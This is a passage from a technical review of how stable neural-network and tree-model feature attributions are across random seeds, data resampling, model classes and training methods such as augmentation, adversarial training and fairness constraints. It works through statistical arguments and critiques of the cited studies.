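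$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zeros scores 50. A feature with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 6 and zeros in 20% of runs scores 19.2, even though its median is higher.

In a simulation with 600 examples, 10 of 1,000 features carried a signal. A single run gave the strongest of these 10 a SHAP score of zero, but RoSHAP, calculated over 1,000 bootstrap runs, ranked that feature first. The two lowest-ranked of the 10 still came only 53rd and 85th.

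RoSHAP can rank features too low when they can replace each other. Suppose two features are near-copies and the model relies on only one of them in each run, so that each has a total of 10 in half the runs and 0 in the other half. Each then scores 10, while a feature whose total is always close to 5, with a standard deviation of 1, scores 25. RoSHAP therefore ranks both near-copies below that feature, even though together they are more important in every run.

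Xiang and colleagues also retrained a vision transformer, a type of image network, on 50 bootstrap samples of CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a ship, the highest-scoring patch was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. This is only one example.

With millions of examples, some rankings barely change. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, used the medical records of 11.8 million patients to find diagnosis codes that help predict opioid use disorder. They ranked 1,908 codes on each of several bootstrap samples of the training data and compared the top 100 across samples. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.983 for a score based on the neural tangent kernel and 0.765 for SHAP on boosted trees. For a single pair of samples, these values would mean that the two top-100 lists shared about 99 and 87 codes, respectively,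 compared with about five by chance.

The neural tangent kernel is a theory that describes how very wide networks learn in terms of their gradients at the start of training. Ding and colleagues' score borrows this idea but involves no neural network and no training. It starts from a logistic regression that predicts the same probability $r$, the overall prevalence of the disorder, for everyone. The score of code $d$ is the total size of its gradient over all encounters $e$ between patients and doctors:

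$$S_d = \sum_e |r - y_e|\,x_d(e).$$

Here $y_e$ is 1 if the patient has the disorder and 0 otherwise, and $x_d(e)$ increases with the number of the patient's encounters in which the code appears. The score doesn't depend on a random seed, so only the sample can change it. A sum over millions of encounters varies very little between bootstrap samples.

The absolute value also makes the ranking more stable. If the disorder is as common among encounters as among patients, the formula becomes

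$$S_d = N\,r(1-r)\,(\bar x_{\text{cases}} + \bar x_{\text{others}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of encounters and each $\bar x$ is the average of $x_d$ in one group. Without the absolute value, the two averages would be subtracted instead of added. The score therefore mostly measures how common a code is, and a code that is equally common in both groups can rank high. Common codes stay common in every large sample.

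So the 0.983 is a finding about the data and doesn't show that retrained networks rely on the same codes. The 0.765 does include the effect of refitting a model, but that model is a set of boosted trees, and it is unclear whether its seed stayed the same. The stable, kernel-based ranking was still useful. When Ding and colleagues trained a transformer on its top 500 codes, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.291, compared with 0.266 for the top 500 codes in the SHAP ranking.

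### Adding irrelevant features

*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that combine several types of molecular measurement. One of its datasets has 60 samples of lung cells, and the network has to recognise which are infected with influenza. One part of the network processes proteins and another processes metabolites (small molecules), and a final part combines the two.

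SHAP rankings varied considerably between training runs on the same data. Every training step used all the examples, so the runs differed only in their initial weights and dropout. Even the eight molecules with the best average ranks sometimes dropped from the top 1% to around the middle. Some other molecules usually ranked very low but occasionally came near the top.

Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 random features to the metabolite data, in several steps, and trained ten networks at each level. They compared the rankings of the real features with those from networks trained without the random ones, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks. The correlation was generally high but fell steadily as they added more random features, even though the networks still classified the test samples almost perfectly.

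The initial weights and dropout varied at every noise level, so they can't by themselves explain the steady fall. The added features seem to have lowered the metabolites' ranks relative to the proteins', while the ranks among metabolites varied about as much as before. A molecule's rank can depend on how many irrelevant features are in the same group, which matters when comparing different types of measurement.

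Changing the layer sizes gave inconsistent results. In a smaller network, enlarging the metabolite part and shrinking the protein part as the noise increased kept the rankings more stable, but accuracy fell. In a network with a larger protein part, the rankings were more stable when the layer sizes stayed fixed.

### Noisy data and newer data

Companies often retrain a model when they get newer data. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, tested how two kinds of change in the data affect the explanations of small networks. For loan data with 23 features, they added random noise to every training example. For life expectancy data from different countries, with 18 features, they trained one network on the years before 2012 and another on all years. They retrained from the same initial weights, so differences in initialization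 did not affect the results.

The table shows the share of one network's top five features that were also in the other's top five with the same sign. SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many slightly altered copies of the input.

| Attribution method | Loan data, noise added | Life expectancy, later years added |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.70 | 0.61 |
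| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Random rankings with random signs would score about 0.11 on the loan data and 0.14 on life expectancy, so all the methods did much better than chance. But input gradients gave the same five features with the same signs for only 1% of loan applicants, compared with 90% for SmoothGrad. Both methods explained the same kind of networks, so the result depends heavily on the attribution method.

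The life-expectancy experiment is a mild test of a changing population because the second training set contains all of the first. The population could change much more if a model were moved to a different country or hospital.

Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the weights can move when a network continues training on new data:

$$\lVert\theta_2 - \theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

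Here $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the total distance between the examples in the two datasets after matching them as closely as possible. $L$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and $C$ is a small constant. The weights can therefore change more when the data change more, and less when weight decay is stronger.

The derivation assumes that each dataset leads to a single set of final weights, which excludes the main reason seeds matter. The experiments still agreed with its predictions, even when Meyer and colleagues retrained from scratch. On the life expectancy data, the average change in the gradients fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.003 with strong weight decay. Some of that drop may only reflect smaller gradients overall, since weight decay shrinks the weights. But agreement on the top features, which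 doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, also improved on the loan data.

### Does a new sample or a new seed change more?

Caraker and colleagues used boosted trees to compare the effect of changing the training data with the effect of changing the random seed. They trained 50 models with the same seed on different random selections of 80% of the rows, and another 50 with different seeds on the same rows.

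| What varied | Mean Kendall's tau | Unstable feature pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the training set | 0.459 | 45 |
| Random seed | 0.393 | 67 |

The paper concludes that resampling causes "comparable or greater instability", but both measures in the table show more instability from reseeding. Only the least stable pair of features changed order slightly more often under resampling (0.509, against 0.470 under reseeding).

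The experiment also underestimates the effect of a new sample, because any two selections of 80% of the same rows share most of their rows. For a simple average, the variance between such selections is only a fifth of the variance between fresh samples of the same size. If SHAP rankings behave roughly like averages, fresh samples could well change them more than new seeds did.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. The seed in these boosted trees determines which rows each tree is trained on, so changing the seed is a kind of resampling. When Caraker and colleagues trained every tree on all the rows and features, the seed had no effect. A neural network's seed also sets its initial weights, which have no equivalent in boosted trees.

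The clearest evidence for neural networks comes from Black and colleagues, who found that a new seed usually changes attributions more than removing one training example does. This may not hold for a whole new sample, which replaces many examples and changes what the network sees at each training step. If the seed is fixed, the initial weights are the main thing that stays the same. A new sample may therefore change attributions more than a new seed when initial weights have little influence, as seemed to be the case in Woerl and colleagues' image networks. The seed could matter more when initial weights have more influence, as in Apicella and colleagues' tabular networks.

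A direct test would be to train a network on every combination of, say, ten freshly drawn training sets and ten seeds, then compare the networks' attributions on one fixed set of test inputs. Differences between networks with the same training set but different seeds would show the effect of reseeding, and differences between those with the same seed but different training sets would show the effect of new data.

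## Do different ways of training lead networks to rely on different features?

Two networks almost always give different attributions, even when they are trained in the same way with different seeds. The training method therefore matters only if attributions differ more between networks trained by different methods than between networks trained by the same method.

To test this, train several networks with method A and several with method B on the same data, and explain the same inputs with the same attribution method. Let $S_{AA}$ be the average Spearman's rho between two A networks, $S_{BB}$ the average between two B networks, and $S_{AB}$ the average between an A network and a B network. The effect of the method is then

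$$G = \frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB}}{2} - S_{AB}.$$

Suppose the average agreement is 0.8 between two A networks, 0.6 between two B networks, and 0.65 between an A network and a B network. Then $G$ is only 0.05, and two B networks agree less with each other than with an A network. A researcher who trained one network with each method would see only the 0.65, and might mistakenly conclude that the method changes the ranking a lot.

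If we rescale each ranking to a vector with mean zero and length one, rho is the dot product of two such vectors. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average vectors over all the runs each method could produce. For independent runs, the expected value of $G$ is $\tfrac12\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$. This expected value is zero exactly when both methods lead to the same average ranking, however much single runs vary.

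A permutation test can show whether $G$ is larger than chance would produce. It divides the networks into two groups in every possible way and recomputes $G$ each time. Ten networks can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so if the true division gives the largest $G$, the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. With three networks per method there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however much the methods differ.

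### Trees, linear models and neural networks

The largest comparison of model classes used tabular data and mostly models other than neural networks. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. The study compared SHAP feature rankings only on test inputs that all five models put in the same class, which was 68.3% of inputs on average. Rankings from two tree-based models agreed more closely (mean rho 0.676) than rankings from a tree-based model and the logistic regression (0.415).

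Tree-based models also differ among themselves. Three kinds of boosted trees agreed with each other at 0.71–0.73, but they agreed with random forests, which average many independently grown trees, at about 0.6. Different linear models agreed with each other at 0.79 on average.

Thackshanaramana's main evidence that retraining can't explain the gap is a smaller experiment on 20 datasets with fixed training and test sets. XGBoost models with different seeds had a rho of exactly 1, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost with default settings uses all the rows and columns for every tree, and Caraker and colleagues found that the seed then has no effect. The experiment therefore probably compared each model with an identical copy, which wouldn't show how much retraining changes a model whose training involves randomness.

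The attribution method may also contribute to the gap. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can treat correlated features differently, depending on their settings. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more linear. Running KernelSHAP on the trees would show whether the choice of SHAP algorithm also matters.

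There is still good reason to expect linear models and trees to differ somewhat. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, which doesn't depend on any other feature. A tree can learn that experience matters more for people with a degree, and its SHAP value for experience then depends on education. The paper goes further and claims that the gap disappears if and only if the data contain no such interactions. This can't be right, because a target of $x_1^2$ involves no interaction, yet a tree can learn it and a linear model can't.

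The difference can matter when checking a model for discrimination. For 200 people whose income XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, XGBoost mainly used marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression mainly used education, sex and age. An auditor who looks for sex among the top three features would flag only the logistic regression. However, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost may be getting much the same information from it.

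A further experiment included neural networks. The last column below applies the formula for $G$ to its averages.

| Classes compared | Agreement within each class | Agreement between classes | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and tree | 0.827 and 0.717 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| Linear and neural | 0.827 and 0.552 | 0.509 | 0.18 |
| Tree and neural | 0.717 and 0.552 | 0.509 | 0.13 |

Neural networks agreed with each other (0.552) only slightly more than with trees (0.509). Models that vary a lot between runs agree poorly with every other model, so this small gap doesn't show that class hardly matters. $G$ accounts for this variation and suggests that networks and trees do have different average rankings. These values are rough, since pairs within the tree and linear classes can combine two algorithms, such as XGBoost and random forest. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the low agreement among networks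 doesn't fit neatly with an explanation based on model class.

### Does a shared checkpoint make networks more alike?

In the CamemBERT experiments, explanations varied between fine-tuning runs even though all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds to classify sentences as positive or negative. They scored each token by the attention it received, averaged over the whole network. The token rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.956, but 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had a flip rate above 10%. If one of the five runs ranks a pair differently from the others, the flip rate is 20%, so a pair counts as unstable here whenever the runs did not all rank it in the same order.

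This is weak evidence that the networks rely on the same words, because it comes from ten sentences and attention weights don't show how changing a word would affect the output. Attention may also look similar because fine-tuning hardly altered it. Comparing each network with the original checkpoint would show how much of the 0.956 comes from pretraining.

Tests of behaviour show much larger differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. A network that only checks for shared words will classify "the dog scared the cat" as implying "the cat scared the dog", so a score near zero on these pairs is direct evidence that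 the network ignores word order.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that these 100 networks fall into two groups. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

and recorded the loss along the way. Between two networks that ignore word order, the loss stayed low, as it did between two that use sentence structure. Between networks from different groups, it rose in the middle. They found similar groups in networks fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Longer training moved some networks near the boundary into the larger group, but those well inside the smaller group stayed there.

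Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can rely on different features, even if their training runs differ only in the random seed and their accuracy is almost identical.

The checkpoint itself comes from one random run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers with different seeds on statements about the relative positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On examples that combined both regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. Only 15 of the networks scored 0.30 or more.

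They also fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the checkpoint, except for checkpoints with middling scores. The experiment measures generalisation on an artificial task, not attributions, but it suggests that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint could agree on features that networks fine-tuned from another checkpoint, pretrained in the same way, would not rely on. A fair comparison with training from scratch would have to repeat the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning.

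### Finding a feature that only one method uses

Most of the comparisons so far start from a list of features. For photographs there is no such list, and nobody may have thought of the feature that distinguishes two training methods. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for it through the training examples, on the assumption that networks which use different features also learn from different examples. Their method has four steps:

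1. Train many networks with each method on random subsets of the training set. For each test image, fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which training examples the subset contained. Its coefficients $\theta$ show how much each training example matters for that image.
2. Scale the coefficients to length one, and remove from method 1's the part that they have in common with method 2's: $\theta^{(1\setminus2)} = \theta^{(1)} - (\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)})\,\theta^{(2)}$.
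3. Use principal component analysis to find the main patterns in what is left, and collect the test images that fit each pattern best.
4. Look at these images, guess what they have in common, add that feature to other images, and measure how the predictions of both kinds of network change.

Suppose there are only two training examples, with coefficients (0.6, 0.8) for method 1 and (1, 0) for method 2. Removing the common part from method 1's coefficients leaves (0, 0.8), so the second example matters only to method 1. The first three steps produce a guess about a feature, and the fourth tests whether the networks respond to it.

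Shah and colleagues compared networks trained with and without data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), with and without pretraining on ImageNet photographs, and with different learning rates and batch sizes. The table shows how each added feature changed the networks' average confidence in a class.

| Feature added | Class | Change in confidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11 with augmentation, +1 without |
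| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 with augmentation, +2 without |
| Yellow patch | Landbird | +12 from scratch, −4 with pretraining |
| Human face | Landbird | −1 from scratch, +4 with pretraining |
| Two rectangles | Truck | +7 with a low learning rate and large batches, +2 with a high rate and small batches |

(The paper also gives the spider-web effect as 13 and as 15 points, but the contrast with 1 point is clear in each case.)

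Augmentation can increase reliance on a misleading clue even as it improves accuracy, possibly because a random crop can remove the spider from an image and leave only the web, while the label stays the same. Pretraining removed reliance on one misleading clue but introduced reliance on another. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on misleading attributes.

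Because the effects are averages over networks, one unusual seed is unlikely to produce them. But an average doesn't show how consistent the networks are. A rise of 11 points could mean that spider webs cause an 11-point rise in every network, or a 55-point rise in a fifth of them and none in the rest. Test accuracy also differed, at 89% with augmentation and 81% without, and 89.1% with pretraining and 63.9% from scratch, so some of the differences in the effects may be between more and less accurate networks.

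*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a later study of the influence of training examples, also accounts for differences between random seeds by averaging each example's score over several independently trained networks.

### Texture and shape

The popular belief that convolutional image networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape, comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which of the two determined the answer. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this measures which clue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it relies on each one. They instead weakened one clue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

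They cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape. Shuffling a coarser 3 × 3 grid disrupted only the overall shape. They smoothed out texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows how accurate two ResNet50 networks and 20 human participants were on the altered images, as a share of their accuracy on the originals.

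| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

The two networks have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original images (95.4% and 93.1%), but the one with standard training depends far more on local shape. Modern training uses stronger augmentation, more regularisation and longer schedules, and the experiment doesn't show which of these causes the difference.

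It is also uncertain how much of the 34-point difference comes from the training method, because the table has only one network for each method. The BERT experiment showed that accuracy on unusual inputs can vary widely even between networks that are equally accurate on ordinary ones. Burgert and colleagues point out that some modern augmentations also disrupt images, for example by blanking out patches, so the network may simply have learned to handle damaged images.

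### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input. At each step it looks for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, within a size limit,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta), y\bigr),$$

and trains the network on the altered image. This could make networks more alike by discouraging them from using fragile patterns that differ from one run to the next.

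*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures how far two networks ignore the same changes to an image. It compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, using four architectures with two seeds each. Two ResNets generally ignored many of the same changes if they were trained the same way, but fewer if only one of them had adversarial training. With adversarial training, even networks with different architectures became similar in the changes they ignored.

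Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* that networks with different architectures become more similar as their robustness increases. To test this, they made "inverted" images by altering an unrelated picture until network A represented the picture almost exactly as it represents a photograph of, say, a dog. If A recognises dogs by their fur alone, the picture gains fur but no ears, and a network that relies on ears will not recognise it as a dog.

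*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the test with more datasets and measures. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, networks agreed more often about each other's inverted images as robustness increased. This supports the idea that robust networks use more similar features. But inverted images from robust networks contain visible parts of the object, which may make them easier for any network to recognise and explain part of the increase. Showing these images to ordinary networks as well would help to separate the two explanations.

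As robustness increased, robust networks agreed less about which class a normal photograph belonged to. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of this to the final layer. When they replaced that layer with a newly trained one, the robust networks agreed more than ordinary networks did. Networks that rely on similar features can therefore still make different predictions.

Adversarial training does not reliably make attributions more stable. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes networks trained with five seeds on data from university courses. Adversarial training made explanations more consistent for a method that looks for changes to an input that would reverse the prediction, but not for other methods of scoring importance.

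### Fairness constraints

A fairness constraint requires a model to treat groups of people similarly by some measure, such as error rate. A constraint on error rates could change which features a network uses, since it penalises features that lead to different rates between groups. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) compared global SHAP rankings before and after adding such a constraint for Black and non-Black people.

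| Dataset | Features | Rho, neural network | Rho, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection in children | 7 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 9 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Bleeding in heart patients | 210 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The neural networks' rankings changed more, but there is only one network for each condition, so we can't tell how much of the change would have come from retraining without a constraint. In Thackshanaramana's experiment, the rankings of ordinary neural networks had an agreement of only 0.552, although those were local rankings on other data. The share of infections detected by the constrained infection network also fell from 52% to 1%, so the 0.61 is a comparison between a useful network and one that almost always predicts "no infection".

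Anderson and Visweswaran also misinterpret their significance tests. They test whether two rankings are unrelated, and when they can't rule this out, they conclude that the rankings differ. Their conclusion therefore depends on the number of features. They treat a random forest's rankings of seven features as significantly different at a rho of 0.93, but a network's rankings of 210 features for non-Black heart patients as stable at 0.76.

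*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports that a constraint equalising the rate of positive predictions between groups tended to spread SHAP scores over more features, so that a few no longer dominated. The explanations are for single, randomly chosen examples, and randomness in the constraint may account for some of the variation.

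## Why can equally accurate networks rely on different features?

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training examples. Two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways have the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. The two-copy example involved complete redundancy, but partial redundancy can also lead networks to rely on different features, and so can causes that involve no redundancy.

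### When two features can replace each other

Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about what redundancy does to rankings. It concerns three properties that a user might want from a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts A above B whenever a model gives A the higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every good model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

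If two good models score features A and B in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first for every model, including the one that scores B higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem assumes only the two opposite orders, so it applies to any kind of model and any attribution method. But it nearly restates that assumption, and it is harder to say when good models will score features in opposite orders.

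They show that this is inevitable if A and B are interchangeable, which requires four conditions. Swapping A and B must leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping them inside a model must give another model of the same kind, which is true of neural networks because one can exchange the weights attached to two inputs. Training must be random and treat all features alike. The two scores must not be exactly equal, a condition for which they give only an informal argument. Under these conditions, every model that ranks A higher has a counterpart, with A and B swapped, that ranks B higher. The two models have the same expected loss, and training is equally likely to produce either. Each order therefore has a probability of one half.

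That probability covers new samples of data as well as new seeds. In any one dataset, either A or B will usually predict the target slightly better by chance. If this small advantage outweighs the randomness in training, the same feature may rank first for every seed.

The inevitability theorem is also broader than its proof supports, because it covers any positive correlation, while the proof relies on a symmetry between A and B that correlated features need not have. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem, but the mirror-image argument works just as well for two independent features that matter equally.

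What correlation does change is how far the scores can move. Take the best linear model of some target, and two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Moving an amount of weight $\delta$ from one feature to the other raises the mean squared error by

$$2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

Moving a weight of $\delta = 0.5$ from one feature to the other raises the loss by 0.5 if the features are independent, but by only 0.01 if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.98. For a fixed tolerance in the loss, the amount of weight that can move is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so good models can differ much more when features are strongly correlated.

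The size of the imbalance within a single model depends on the training method. In boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors that earlier ones left. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), if the first tree splits on A when B would have done almost as well, later trees tend to choose A again. This is because the remaining errors contain less of the signal the two features share, but slightly favour A. In line with this, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave less reproducible rankings than a standard one.

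Caraker and colleagues derive from a simplified version of this mechanism that the first feature's importance should be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations at that correlation, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They therefore treat their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean can verify that such a formula follows from its assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy those assumptions.

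They derive no such ratio for neural networks. They show only that the impossibility applies if training makes one feature dominate each correlated group, and if any feature in the group can be the dominant one. They describe their extension based on the neural tangent kernel as conjectural. The effect may still be large in practice. In their breast-cancer experiments, more than twice as many feature pairs were unstable across neural networks as across boosted trees.

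### How often does the order change?

Let the gap between two features be A's score minus B's in one run. Suppose that across runs the gap has a mean of $\Delta$, which is zero or positive, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that it follows a normal distribution. The probability that a run reverses the usual order is then

$$p = \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Two independent runs then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, as for any flip rate.

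| $\Delta/\sigma$ | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

So a small gap is harmless if it hardly varies between runs, while a large gap can reverse if it varies a lot.

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets. It worked well when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, for instance, it predicted an average flip rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. Below 0.5, it predicted 40% but the observed rate was 18%, possibly because unimportant features often tie at zero and a tie doesn't count as a reversal.

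The normal distribution may suit neural networks less well than it suits boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues warn that a few seeds can give extreme attributions in deep networks. Networks may also fall into distinct groups, as the fine-tuned BERT models did. If the gap is 3 in 70% of runs and −1 in the other 30%, its mean is 1.8 and its standard deviation is 1.83. The formula then predicts a flip rate of 16%, about half the true rate of 30%. With enough runs, counting the reversals directly is safer.

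The formula also explains why correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues tested boosted trees on 32,581 loans from the lending company Lending Club, using 22 features. Three pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.5, but none of these pairs changed order. The strongest correlation, 0.86, was between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, so $\Delta$ was far larger than $\sigma$.

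In the breast-cancer data, by contrast, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance (0.940 and 0.901), and their importance ranking reversed in 48% of boosted-tree runs. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its ranking reversed in 2% of runs.

In one simulation, more strongly correlated features needed a larger difference in their true effects to keep a stable order. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 was enough to stop all reversals, but at 0.99, even a difference of 1.0 left a flip rate of 48%. These thresholds are unreliable, because at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, this simulation gave a flip rate of 48%, while another one in the same paper gave zero.

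Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each dataset and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. Such pairs appeared in 71 datasets, and 52 datasets (68% of all 77) had at least one pair with a flip rate above 10%. That proportion was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

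The paper's introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure this. It counted a dataset if any pair of features in the ranking was unstable, even if both features were unimportant. This also helps explain why datasets with many features did so badly, since they contain many more pairs.

The 68% could be too high or too low. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because 20 runs often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But a pair with a lower true rate can also exceed the threshold by chance. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold is 90%. Every model in the survey was also a boosted tree, so the 68% isn't an estimate for neural networks.

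### Nearly identical outputs, different gradients

Two networks can have very different gradients even if no feature is redundant. Take a function $f(x)$ of a single variable and add a fine ripple:

$$g(x) = f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad g'(x) = f'(x) + 10\cos(1000x).$$

The outputs differ by at most 0.01, which hardly affects accuracy, but the gradients differ by up to 10. If $f$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, the slope of $g$ varies between −9 and 11. An ordinary training loss compares outputs with targets but doesn't measure slopes, so it does little to remove such ripples.

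This problem fully affects input gradients. It affects SmoothGrad much less, because SmoothGrad averages the gradient over nearby inputs. In this example, averaging over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added to $x$ would cancel the ripple almost completely. Occlusion and exact SHAP values use differences between outputs, so if two functions differ by at most 0.01 on every input, these scores can differ by at most 0.02.

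In this one-variable example, the ripple can barely change the Integrated Gradients score, because that score equals the difference between two outputs. With several features, this is guaranteed only for the *total* of the scores. Suppose the ripple is $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero, so the ripple adds nothing to the output, but its gradient is (10, −10) at every point. It therefore adds 10 to the first feature's score and subtracts 10 from the second's. Few directions produce an effect this large. For the input (1, 0.9), the ripple changes each score by less than 0.1.

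Two networks can differ even more if they agree only on the predicted class, and not on the output itself. Black and colleagues prove that for any binary classifier there is another that predicts the same class for every input but has the gradients of an almost arbitrary function $g$, except close to the decision boundary. Within each region where the classifier predicts one class, they shift $g$ up or down by a constant so that its sign matches that class. The shift changes neither the gradients of $g$ nor the differences between its outputs within a region, so occlusion and SHAP aren't generally guaranteed to agree across the two classifiers either.

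These constructions show what is possible, but a trained network is unlikely to contain such a regular ripple. The loan-data results of Meyer and colleagues fit the idea that fine irregularities matter, since SmoothGrad was much more stable than plain gradients. But ripples can't explain everything, because occlusion, which measures real changes in the output, showed the same trends as the gradient-based methods in the experiments of Apicella and colleagues.

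### Different solutions from different starting weights

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the starting weights and the order of the training examples can determine which one training reaches. This is possible because the loss is non-convex. A convex loss has no separate valleys, since the loss midway between two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their losses.

A convex problem can still have many optimal solutions. Fitting the linear model in the two-copy example is convex, yet every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ is optimal. Adding even a tiny penalty on $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ leaves only one solution, in which the weights are equal. Support vector machines include a penalty of this kind, so they have one optimum and retraining hardly changes them.

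Watson and colleagues infer from the SVM's high consistency that random training may cause the inconsistency in neural networks' explanations. This is plausible, but non-convexity isn't the only difference between the networks and the SVM. The SVM uses a fixed measure of similarity between images, whereas a network learns its own features. The SVM was also less accurate, at about 94% on the handwritten digits, while most of the networks reached 98–99%.

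A small calculation shows how a network's layered structure can make the starting weights matter more. When gradient descent trains the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on the two-copy data, starting from weights of 0.0004 and 0.0001, it changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Their difference therefore stays at 0.0003, and both end very close to ½.

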